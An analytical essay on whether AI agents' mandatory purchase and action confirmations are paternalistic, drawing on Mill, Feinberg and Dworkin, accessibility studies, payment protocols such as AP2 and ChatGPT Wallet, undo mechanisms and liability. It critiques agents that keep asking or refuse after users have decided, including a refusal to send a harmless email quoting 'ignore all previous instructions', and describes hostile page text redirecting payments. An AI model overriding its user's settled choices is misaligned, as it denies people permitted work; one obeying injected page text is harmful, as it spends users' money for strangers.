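Suppose the user in the hotel example has read the vendor's warnings and chosen the most autonomous mode. The user tells the agent to book a prepaid room for up to €600 as soon as one becomes available, without asking. At two in the morning the agent finds one and asks anyway. The booking is legal, and the money belongs to the user. If the user had given a human assistant a bank card and the same instruction, few people would expect the assistant to call first. The vendor seems to have replaced the user's judgement of the risk with its own, in a matter that is the user's business.

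The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the one interfering believes this will make them better off. A mandatory confirmation appears to meet this definition if the vendor adds it to protect users from their own choices.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). In the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, he argued that adults whose conduct affects nobody else should have "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the consequences". A user who gives an agent maximum autonomy may expect it to book the wrong weekend now and then, and prefer that to being woken up to confirm a booking.

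*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg regarded a competent person's control over their own affairs as all or nothing. In his view, if a choice is voluntary and affects only the person making it, the state may not coerce them, however small the coercion and however large the harm it would prevent. A vendor might defend mandatory confirmations by saying that a yes takes only a second, but Feinberg would not have accepted that kind of excuse from a state.

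Feinberg was writing about governments, and a software company cannot fine or imprison anyone. Its customers can also switch to another product, although the main browser agents all describe some stop before a payment. The objection is therefore weaker against a vendor than against a law, but it is still reasonable, especially when the product offers a mode called "Skip all approvals". A vendor could say that its customers agreed to the confirmations by choosing the product, but this argument holds only if it told them clearly which ones they could not switch off.

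Some users treat persistent prompts as defects. A report in Unity's bug tracker says that an agent keeps asking the user to press "Allow" even when every autonomy option is enabled, and that it should proceed without repeated prompts. On a Google forum, Yasin_Hassanien, in *Browser Use Issue allow always doesnt work*, complains of having to click repeatedly after giving permission. The reply suggests changing another setting and does not defend the prompts as a safeguard. Two posts can't show how common this view is, and neither is about a payment.

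*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found a more general form of the same problem. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or give approval in advance. In its agent mode, which used a remote browser, users could not set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Users could not reduce the number of questions in chat mode or increase it in agent mode, which makes it harder to believe that the vendor had matched the questions to the risk.

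### Absent users and disabled users

Suppose the agent finds the room for €450 at two in the morning, but the user doesn't wake to confirm the booking until seven, when the price is €600. The confirmation has cost the user €150, and if the room has gone, they lose the trip. Mill argued that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford the higher price. He was objecting to taxes meant to discourage drinking. No vendor adds a confirmation to discourage hotel bookings, but the few seconds it takes a user who is awake can become a delay with a similar effect when the user is asleep and cannot book the room.

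Some disabled people most want to delegate the last steps of a purchase. In *Retail Checkout Accessibility*, Taylor (2026), who is blind, describes browsing a shop without trouble and then meeting barriers at the checkout that sometimes make it impossible to finish. Computer Weekly's *Online retail accessibility is failing disabled customers* (2026) reports that disabled shoppers have to find workarounds or give up. An agent that chooses a coat and then hands over at the checkout leaves these users to do the step they need the most help with.

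That is mainly a problem with takeovers. A confirmation in an accessible chat can save a blind user from dealing with the shop's form, because the agent states the item and the price and the user answers yes. It can also supply missing information. TetraLogical's *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025), written by a blind author, reports that even the most accessible shops describe clothes too poorly for someone who cannot see the pictures, so shopping becomes a matter of buying six things and returning five. A confirmation that describes the cut and colour could prevent some of those returns. But for someone who types with a single switch or by moving their eyes, even a short answer takes effort, and ten of them could cancel out the benefit of using an agent.

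Disabled users do not all want fewer questions. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. In interviews, they wanted the agent to ask before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

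The participants' caution made sense, because the best model completed only 52.5% of the commands and a blind user cannot check its work by glancing at the screen. Some participants kept the agent away from banking altogether. The study used models from 2025 and did not cover websites. Participants might want fewer questions from a more reliable agent.

An agent can also make a choice the user never knew existed. *Morae* (2025), a study of an agent that pauses so that blind and low-vision people can choose for themselves, found that in 95% of cases users did not know there were several valid ways to reach their goal. Asking users lets them make that choice themselves. These studies are good evidence for offering accessible confirmations, but they do not show that a blind user who has declined confirmations should have to answer them.

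### Mill's bridge

Mill himself allowed some interference. If someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them and turn them back. This does not really infringe their liberty, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. Similarly, if the user asked for 12 to 14 June and the agent is about to pay for 19 to 21 June, stopping the payment serves the user's own wishes.

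The comparison with Mill's unsafe bridge has a limit, which he states in the same passage. When harm is possible but not certain, others should warn the person but not stop them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A vendor rarely knows that a particular booking is wrong. If the agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, 19 of every 20 confirmations interrupt a user whose booking is correct, which is like stopping someone from crossing a safe bridge. The vendor also had time to warn the user when they chose not to be asked.

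A warning at that point can only be general, however. The user can learn from it that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but not that it has chosen the wrong weekend. A confirmation can show the dates and the cancellation rule. This makes it like the label on a bottle of poison, which Mill thought the law could require because no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. But a buyer can take the bottle home without reading the label, whereas a confirmation holds up the booking until the user responds. A user may also well prefer not to know the cancellation rule at two in the morning.

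Feinberg's soft paternalism is a better defence of confirmations than Mill's bridge example alone. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he accepted intervening to prevent people from harming themselves only if their choice was not substantially voluntary. He also allowed a temporary intervention to find out whether the choice was voluntary, according to a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*. If the choice was voluntary, others must respect it, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop the person anyway.

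A confirmation follows Feinberg's procedure closely, since the agent pauses, asks and then does what the user says. The agent can often learn something by asking, too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. A user may have chosen maximum autonomy because they were tired of approving trivial steps, without thinking about prepaid hotels. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also points out that rules written in advance may not fit later cases. A human assistant allowed to book a hotel without checking might still call if the only available room was in the next town.

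### When a check becomes an obstacle

Feinberg's defence works only until the user answers. Suppose the user replies, "Yes, and that includes prepaid rooms up to €600. I know you might pick the wrong one." The vendor has established that the choice is voluntary. If the agent asks again about the next prepaid room under €600, it is no longer checking whether the user accepts the risk.

An agent can ask for confirmation to learn what the user wants or to check its own work, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent places the same €60 grocery order every week. In the first week, it can learn what the user wants by asking. By the thirtieth, the user has approved the same list 29 times, and the agent learns almost nothing about their wishes from another yes. Asking might still catch an order for 20 litres of milk instead of two. But the user pays for such mistakes and can reasonably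 decide that catching them is not worth a weekly interruption, particularly because people become less attentive to questions they see often.

A confirmation is a check as long as the agent could learn something from the answer that the user has not already told it. If the groceries suddenly cost €95, or the shop has replaced a product with one that contains nuts, the agent has a new reason to ask. If nothing relevant has changed, the confirmation is mostly an obstacle. It is also mostly an obstacle if the user cannot answer before the offer expires, because not answering then has the same effect as refusing.

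The wording of a confirmation also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interference with mistakes about facts from interference with a person's values. "This room is for 19 to 21 June, but you asked for 12 to 14 June" points out a factual mistake, whereas "Are you sure you want to spend this much on a hotel?" questions the user's priorities, which are none of the vendor's business. An agent that asked only about factual mistakes would be much easier to defend against the charge of paternalism.

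*When Should Users Check?* found that well-chosen questions need not slow the user down, but its participants were present throughout and had not opted out of being asked.

*EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of agents, treats seeking confirmation as one way an agent preserves its user's autonomy, meaning the user's capacity to exercise meaningful control. Confirmation does this for a user who wants to be consulted. But deciding when to be consulted is also a form of control, so an agent that ignores that decision does not obviously preserve the user's autonomy by asking more.

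### Is giving up confirmations like selling oneself into slavery?

Another argument in *On Liberty* may seem to justify a confirmation that users cannot switch off. Mill held that a contract by which people sell themselves into slavery should be void. We normally respect a voluntary choice out of regard for the person's liberty, but people who sell themselves into slavery give up all future use of that liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". Applied to AI agents, the argument would be that users must not give up their power to decide.

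Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery offers little support for mandatory confirmations of purchases. A user can change an approval mode the next morning, and nobody else gains a right to the user's obedience. Even a bad hotel booking leaves nearly all of the user's future choices open. Mill also recognised that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He thought people should be able to back out of most commitments, but made a possible exception for those about "money or money's worth", such as a hotel booking.

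Choosing not to be asked would matter more if the user could not take the permission back. Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork and found that a user who had let it read or delete files in a folder could not revoke this access within the session, and that old sessions kept the access. This is a good argument for making permission easy to revoke, which would fix the problem without asking users more questions.

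A reversible setting can also lead to an irreversible act. A user can turn confirmations back on after the agent has deleted the only copy of a thesis, but that will not bring the thesis back. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, discussed at length in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006), has a more useful argument for such cases. He compares some paternalistic rules to an insurance policy that rational people would take out against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions. Because they know they are sometimes careless, they would accept a small loss of freedom in return for that protection.

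Spector objects to using this idea in contract law partly because the two parties would want different things. A buyer might welcome a court's power to cancel a harsh contract, while the seller would oppose it. This is less of a problem for a deletion prompt, because only the user gives up anything. Most people would probably accept one extra question before an agent erased their home folder.

However, this user has declined the insurance. It is awkward to argue that someone would rationally agree to a confirmation when they understand the risk and have just refused it. In Dworkin's own example, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, and his crew carry out his plan by ignoring his later orders. A user who chooses "Always ask" for deletions is like Ulysses, but one who turns the question off has made the opposite choice. The insurance argument therefore supports a default confirmation more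 strongly than a mandatory one.

### The vendor's own reasons

A vendor may have reasons to ask that have nothing to do with the user's welfare. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that whether an act is paternalistic depends on its motive. On her definition, which Spector quotes, people act paternalistically if they put their own judgement in place of another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because they regard their own as better. If you refuse to buy cigarettes for a smoker because you don't want to contribute to an addiction, you are deciding about your own conduct, which is not paternalistic even if you expect someone else to buy them. The refusal would be paternalistic if your only reason were to protect the smoker.

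OpenAI could say something similar about its agent. It has to deal with the complaint when the agent books the wrong room, and a bad purchase can end up in a newspaper, as Operator's purchase of eggs did. On this view, a confirmation is a condition on what the company will do with its own product. Spector adds that refusing to help can be a decision about oneself, but changing someone else's deal cannot. By this test a confirmation is acceptable, because the agent only withholds its own click. If the agent replaced the prepaid room with a more expensive refundable one, OpenAI would be changing the user's plans.

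This reply is quite strong, but vendors can't use every version of it. A company that holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, as Google and Anthropic do, can hardly claim that it asks mainly because it would have to pay for them. Protecting its reputation is a more convincing reason. But OpenAI sorted Operator's risky actions by how harmful and how easily reversed they were, which suggests that it was at least partly trying to protect people. One self-interested motive also shouldn't be enough to answer the objection, because almost any company could then escape it.

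Shiffrin was also concerned with moral reasons, such as not wanting to help one person exploit another, but there is nothing immoral about booking a prepaid hotel room. Spector objects that even in cases of exploitation, the victim's free and informed consent might relieve the helper of responsibility. If so, a vendor is least responsible for a bad booking when the user knowingly accepted the risk, and this is the user whose objection to mandatory confirmations the vendor has to answer.

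A confirmation that a company requires for commercial reasons can be unfair without being paternalistic. A shop that refuses cash to save itself trouble isn't being paternalistic, but its policy can still be unfair to customers who have no card.

### Other people's interests

The charge of paternalism assumes that only the user can be harmed. But an email also affects its recipient, who may believe that the user wrote every word of it. A vendor that requires confirmation to protect the recipient is not being paternalistic towards the user, though the confirmation may be objectionable for other reasons.

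Mill cautioned that possible harm to others does not always justify interference. A vendor that required confirmation for every harmless message about train times could not plausibly claim to be protecting the recipients.

The money an agent spends can also belong to other people. Mill wrote that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns, but not "in acting for another" as if the other person's affairs were their own. If the user and three friends have each paid €150 towards the hotel room, the user's decision to accept the occasional wrong booking puts €450 of the friends' money at risk. The user can't waive protection on their behalf without asking them. An agent rarely knows who contributed, so a confirmation at least gives the user a chance to remember that others did.

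### An intruder's instructions

Vendors can also answer the charge of paternalism on security grounds. A user who tells an agent not to ask has agreed to let it act on the user's own instructions. If text on a hotel's web page makes the agent send money to a stranger, the user never agreed to that payment, so stopping it does not override the user's choice. Of the 21 research designs for agent permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, ten assume that the agent is honest but can be misled by hostile text or make mistakes on its own.

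The user could reply that they accepted this risk as well. People who leave their front door unlocked do not consent to a burglary, but they may still refuse to buy a lock. The security argument therefore shows that the user's waiver does not authorise the stranger's payment, but not quite that the user must accept a safeguard against it. To justify requiring one, the vendor has to rely on harm to others, such as the guests whose addresses an intruder could take from the user's email, or on its own wish not to run a service that thieves can use.

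The agent usually can't tell which actions an intruder has planted. If it could, it would block only those. A confirmation required for security therefore has to cover many ordinary payments, and as successful attacks become rarer, users answer more unnecessary questions for each attack stopped. The security argument is most convincing when there are signs of an intruder, such as an unfamiliar payee or an action unrelated to the task.

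### When the user cannot say yes

Feinberg's defence does not cover bans, such as Anthropic's ban on purchases in Claude in Chrome, because a ban leaves the user no way to answer. Mill similarly accepted labels on poisons but opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make the poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses.

The user can still buy the room by hand, so Anthropic only prevents them from delegating the purchase. The ban is an inconvenience for most people, but it may stop a shopper like Taylor, who sometimes cannot get through a checkout at all, from making the purchase.

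Shiffrin's argument is strongest for outright bans. The friend who will not buy cigarettes is also refusing outright, and a company may decide that it does not want its product to handle payments. An openly stated ban can also be less disruptive than a confirmation. A user who knows in the evening that the agent cannot pay will make other plans, while one who expects it to pay may wake up to find that it stopped to ask for confirmation and no room was booked.

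The interests of other people can justify banning an agent from seriously harmful actions that a user might approve, such as publishing a guest's passport number. But banning it from sending ordinary emails would be out of proportion to any harm the ban prevented.

A prohibition also gives better protection against an intruder, because nobody can trick the user into approving the action. But it also blocks the user's own legitimate actions. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a common attack by telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, although the researchers had written the text themselves. If ChatGPT had asked for confirmation instead, they could have confirmed that the text was theirs and sent the email.

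## What could protect users without a confirmation every time?

Some alternatives to confirming every action have the user set limits in advance, which a shop or payment company enforces. Others let the agent act and then give the user time to reverse the result.

### Spending mandates

A spending mandate is a recorded authorisation that lets an agent buy something later, within stated limits, without asking again. In September 2025, Google published a detailed design for one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets out the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the first version had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate.

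Google released version 0.2 of the protocol on 28 April 2026, and PPC Land reports that this version added payments made while the user is absent. It has only two kinds of mandate, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for the charge. Each can be "open", meaning it contains limits, or "closed", meaning it approves one basket at one price. The open mandates replace the old intent mandate. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards, and version 0.2 was still current in August.

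If the user is present, they see the basket and approve it, much as they would with an ordinary confirmation. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes what happens if they are not. For the hotel room, the steps would be:

1. The agent turns the user's request into limits, such as a maximum of €600.
2. The user reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary program code and not on a language model, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's digital key, so a different agent can't use them.
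3. At two in the morning the agent finds a room, and the hotel sends back a signed checkout with the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment with the limits and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The hotel checks the booking against the user's limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the payment again, and both send signed receipts.

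AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample in which the user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one named shop. The permission expires after an hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase.

These checks must run in fixed code. If a hostile page persuades the agent to pay €900, or to pay a stranger, the card company can still refuse the payment, even if the user is asleep or clicks yes out of habit. A mandate can also include a budget for repeated payments, because a threshold for single purchases can miss a series of small ones.

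A confirmation is better at catching a bad choice that falls within the limits. AP2's standard payment limits cover the amount, payee, card and payment date, but not the date of a hotel stay. Companies can define further limits, so a hotel mandate could require arrival on 12 June and free cancellation. The hotel would then have to supply both facts in a form that software can check against the mandate. Without such limits, someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) puts it.

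The first step is the weakest, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent records the wrong weekend, such as 19 to 21 June, and the user approves it without noticing the mistake, every later check will enforce those dates.

The specification is also inconsistent about price limits. It defines a limit as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so two companies could interpret the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

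Mandates do not remove every last-minute confirmation. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can send the purchase back for the user's approval. In Europe, the bank may also have to authenticate the payer for a specific amount and payee, which an open mandate does not have to specify. Some night-time bookings would therefore still have to wait for the user.

### Tokens and card limits

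OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. Its latest version dates from 17 April 2026, and Lumar's *ACP* still listed that version in November. The protocol's *Delegate payment* describes a token that works once, for one shop and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

The limit on this kind of payment token has a different purpose from a spending mandate. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total, so the token allows €600 for a €600 room and €900 if the agent picks a €900 room. The hotel can't add €50 or charge the card again next month, and a thief gains little by stealing the token. But the user has no protection against the agent's own choice unless they also approve the purchase.

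OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT, which it closed in March 2026 after about five months. On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet, at first for dots, its always-on agents, and only for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without seeing the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so it may later relax this requirement.

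Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that Stripe's wallet, Link, served about 200 agents by October. An agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller, and after the user approves, Link issues a single-use payment credential. Link requires a biometric scan for each purchase and does not accept a password. A scan on the user's phone is a stronger safeguard than a "yes" in a chat, because an agent that mistakes an automated message for permission still can't complete the scan.

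Yet Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises a second option, where the user approves a budget and lets the agent "handle the rest". In April 2026, Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* described spending limits and purchases without further approval as planned features, so the budget option may not be available to everyone yet. If it becomes so, all Link users will be able to switch off a confirmation that used to be mandatory.

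The card networks supply tokens and records to other companies' agents. Mastercard issues "agentic tokens" and passes on data about the user's intent, including the basket, spending limits and how long the permission is valid. Mastercard and Google have also published Verifiable Intent, a specification aligned with AP2 for proving what the user authorised. Visa announced a similar programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025, with tokens for agents and limits that cardholders can set. Its later Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots but does not limit what an agent spends.

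| Design | What limits the agent | When the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, user absent | Signed limits that the shop and payment companies check | Before the agent shops |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | One shop, one checkout, a maximum equal to the total | Not fixed by the token itself |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user's review of each purchase | At each purchase |
| Link | One amount at one seller; a budget is also advertised | At each purchase, or when setting the budget |
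| Mastercard and Visa agent tokens | Spending limits and conditions attached to the token | Depends on the agent that uses the token |

A company that issues cards to its own agents can go further. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with a monthly limit and a limit per purchase. Each attempted payment also triggers a request to the company's software, which by default has two seconds to approve or decline the payment. No person could reliably answer in that time, so the company has to write its rules in advance.

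### Standing instructions to buy

Shops have simpler forms of advance permission. In November 2025, Amazon began letting some customers approve a product and a target price, so that its shopping assistant, Rufus, buys the product automatically when the price falls to the target. Amazon then charges the customer's default card, ships to the default address and sends a notification.

In the same month, Google launched a similar feature for tracked prices, but it asks for approval just before the purchase. The user chooses the product, size, colour and target price, and Google sends a notification when the price drops. At participating shops, the user can then confirm the purchase and delivery details and have Google complete the checkout. A user who is asleep when the notification arrives might miss the offer, whereas Amazon's feature would place the order without waiting.

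An agent has few ways to go wrong when the user has already picked the exact item. If a user asks it to buy a particular €100 suitcase when the price falls to €80, it will probably buy the right one. The bigger risk is that the user's circumstances change while the agent waits. They may have bought a different suitcase in the three weeks before the price fell, and a confirmation would let them stop the second purchase.

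A standing instruction would also suit the hotel booking if the user had already chosen the hotel, room and dates and was only waiting for a lower price. It would be much less suitable for a request like "find us something nice", because the agent would still have to make most of the choices.

### Delays and undo

With a delay, the action goes ahead unless the user objects, instead of waiting for approval as it would with a confirmation. The user has to act only when something is wrong, which is rare if the agent is fairly reliable.

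Gmail holds an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". That is long enough for someone who spots a mistake at once, but not for someone whose agent sends email while they sleep. Outlook's desktop program can hold messages for up to two hours. An agent could queue the email to the other guests, notify the user, and send it an hour later or at nine the next morning, since nobody needs to know the arrival time in the middle of the night.

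A delay catches fewer mistakes than a confirmation. If a user checks the queue before emails go out half the time, and notices 80% of wrong emails when they check, the delay stops 40% of wrong emails. A confirmation read with the same care stops 80%. But if 19 emails in 20 are correct, the delay saves the user from answering 19 unnecessary questions for every 20 sent. That trade seems worthwhile for notes about train times, but not for an email containing a passport number.

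The simplest protection against mistaken deletions is to have the agent move files to the trash instead of erasing them. Gmail and Google Drive normally keep deleted items for 30 days, so a user who notices a mistake a week later can still undo it. The `rm` command that programming agents use bypasses the trash, which is one reason companies treat it with more caution. A backup can restore files that never went through the trash, though a nightly backup will not contain work done since the last one.

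These protections depend on what the agent can access. An agent that can empty the trash or delete the backups can leave the user unable to recover deleted files, and so can an attacker who takes control of the agent. A safer design would let the agent put files in the trash but allow only the user to empty it.

Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days for the deletion of an encryption key to take effect, and they cannot switch this delay off. The key stops working in the meantime, so any program that still needs it will fail, which reveals the mistake while the customer can still cancel the deletion. A service could treat ordinary files the same way, hiding a folder at once and erasing it later. The drawback is that some people delete things because they want them gone, and a folder of medical letters, for example, would stay recoverable for a month.

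A hotel booking can be reversible too if the agent chooses a refundable rate. Suppose a prepaid room costs €600 and a refundable one costs €640. If the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong and the user notices 80% of the errors in time, the right to cancel saves €24 on average. The refundable rate isn't worth an extra €40 just to protect against the agent's mistakes, although it would be worth an extra €20. The user may have other reasons to want it, such as a friend who might drop out. But the agent should not pay more for a refundable room unless the user has allowed it.

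Some effects remain whatever the design:

- A recipient who has read a message cannot unread it. Deleting the email does not make a guest's passport number secret again.
- Other people may already have acted. A friend who received the wrong dates may have bought a train ticket that cannot be refunded.
- A refund does not bring back the last room in town.
- Once the retention period has ended and no backup exists, the files are gone.

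### Giving up one confirmation under conditions

A product that always asks before a payment could keep that rule but let the user waive it for one kind of purchase, up to a stated sum and for a limited time. Such a waiver is narrower than a mode that skips all approvals, and the user knows what they are giving up. The emergency waiver in American mortgage law works similarly.

The user should have to turn off confirmations in a separate step, for instance on a settings page that requires a fingerprint. A chat message should not be enough, because the user may have typed "stop asking me" out of irritation with a trivial question, and text on a web page could imitate such a message. Having the user type in a spending limit instead of accepting a suggested one would make the choice a little harder to overlook. The permission should also expire and not renew automatically.

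For the hotel, email and files, the settings might look like this:

| | Hotel room | Email to the guests | Old travel files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may | Book one room for 12 to 14 June | Send the dates, address and cost to three named friends | Move files from one folder to the trash |
| Limit | €600, including taxes and fees | One message | 500 files, none changed in the past two years |
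| Expires | Friday at midnight | Friday at midnight | When the task ends |
| The agent still asks if | The total or the cancellation rule is unclear | There is an attachment, an identity number or a new recipient | Anyone else has access to the files |
| Time to undo | None, if the room is prepaid | One hour before sending | 30 days, and only the user can empty the trash |

If the agent finds a room for €540 plus €45 in tax, it books at once because the total is €585. A room for €590 plus €30 in tax costs €620, so the agent has to ask, and the user may lose the room. The agent also asks if the hotel's page mentions a mandatory charge without giving the amount. The agent sends the email after an hour unless the user stops it, but a draft that includes a guest's passport number waits for approval. If the folder contains photographs that the friends can also open, the agent doesn't delete them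 until the user answers.

Fixed code can check most of these conditions, including the sum, the recipients and the age of a file, but the model still has to judge whether a cancellation rule is clear. For the payment, the product could combine the opt-out with a spending mandate. The opt-out would stop the agent from asking, and the mandate would give the card company a reason to refuse €620 even if the agent had added up the charges wrongly.

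Filling in these settings takes longer than answering "yes" once, so they make little sense for a single booking when the user is available to confirm it. They are worth filling in if the user will be on a flight, if the same purchase recurs, or if a disability makes answering difficult.

### Who pays when the agent stays within its limits?

Suppose the agent books a room for €585 on the wrong weekend, and the user's mandate mentioned only the price. Under the general law of agency, people are bound by what their representative does within the authority they gave. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, and notes that courts have not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems. If they do, the user will probably have to pay for the room.

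A signed mandate may even weaken the user's position, because the hotel can now prove that the user authorised a purchase of this size. The user is in a better position if the mandate included the dates, because AP2 requires the hotel to check the booking against the limits it receives. A hotel that accepted the wrong weekend would have broken the protocol's rules, and the user could argue that the hotel should bear the loss.

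According to an article in Stuff (2026), AP2 shows what each party saw but does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The evidence may also be less direct than it seems, because in one version of the design the agent's provider signs the mandate in place of the user. The signature then shows that the provider vouched for the approval.

With a payment token, the user is in much the same position as with any other card purchase. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the shop and its payment processor, so the user knows whom to approach but not whether they will get the money back. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, but a user who approved a booking for the wrong weekend with a fingerprint has a weak case. With a standing instruction, the loss is usually small because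 the buyer can often return the goods.

Delays put the loss on whoever fails to act in time. If the user misses the one-hour window, the email goes out, and the guest whose details it contains may suffer more than the user. A trash folder prevents almost all loss for 30 days, but after that the deleted items may be lost completely. The user would bear that loss unless a defect in the agent made its manufacturer liable.

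Under a conditional opt-out, too, the user bears the loss, at least in the seller's view. PYMNTS reports that the retailer Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. Liability between companies is less settled. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) called liability for unintended purchases "wide open", with each company negotiating its own terms.

The agent's vendor could instead agree to cover mistakes within the approved limits. If the agent gets one €600 prepaid booking in 200 wrong and each error costs the full price, the cover costs €3 per booking on average, plus administration. At one error in 20, it costs €30. The vendor would have a financial reason to make the agent more accurate and to have it ask the user when a question was likely to prevent a loss. The vendor would need a record of the original instruction as well as the limits, to tell whether the agent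 had confused the dates, which it would cover, or the user had typed the wrong ones, which it would not.
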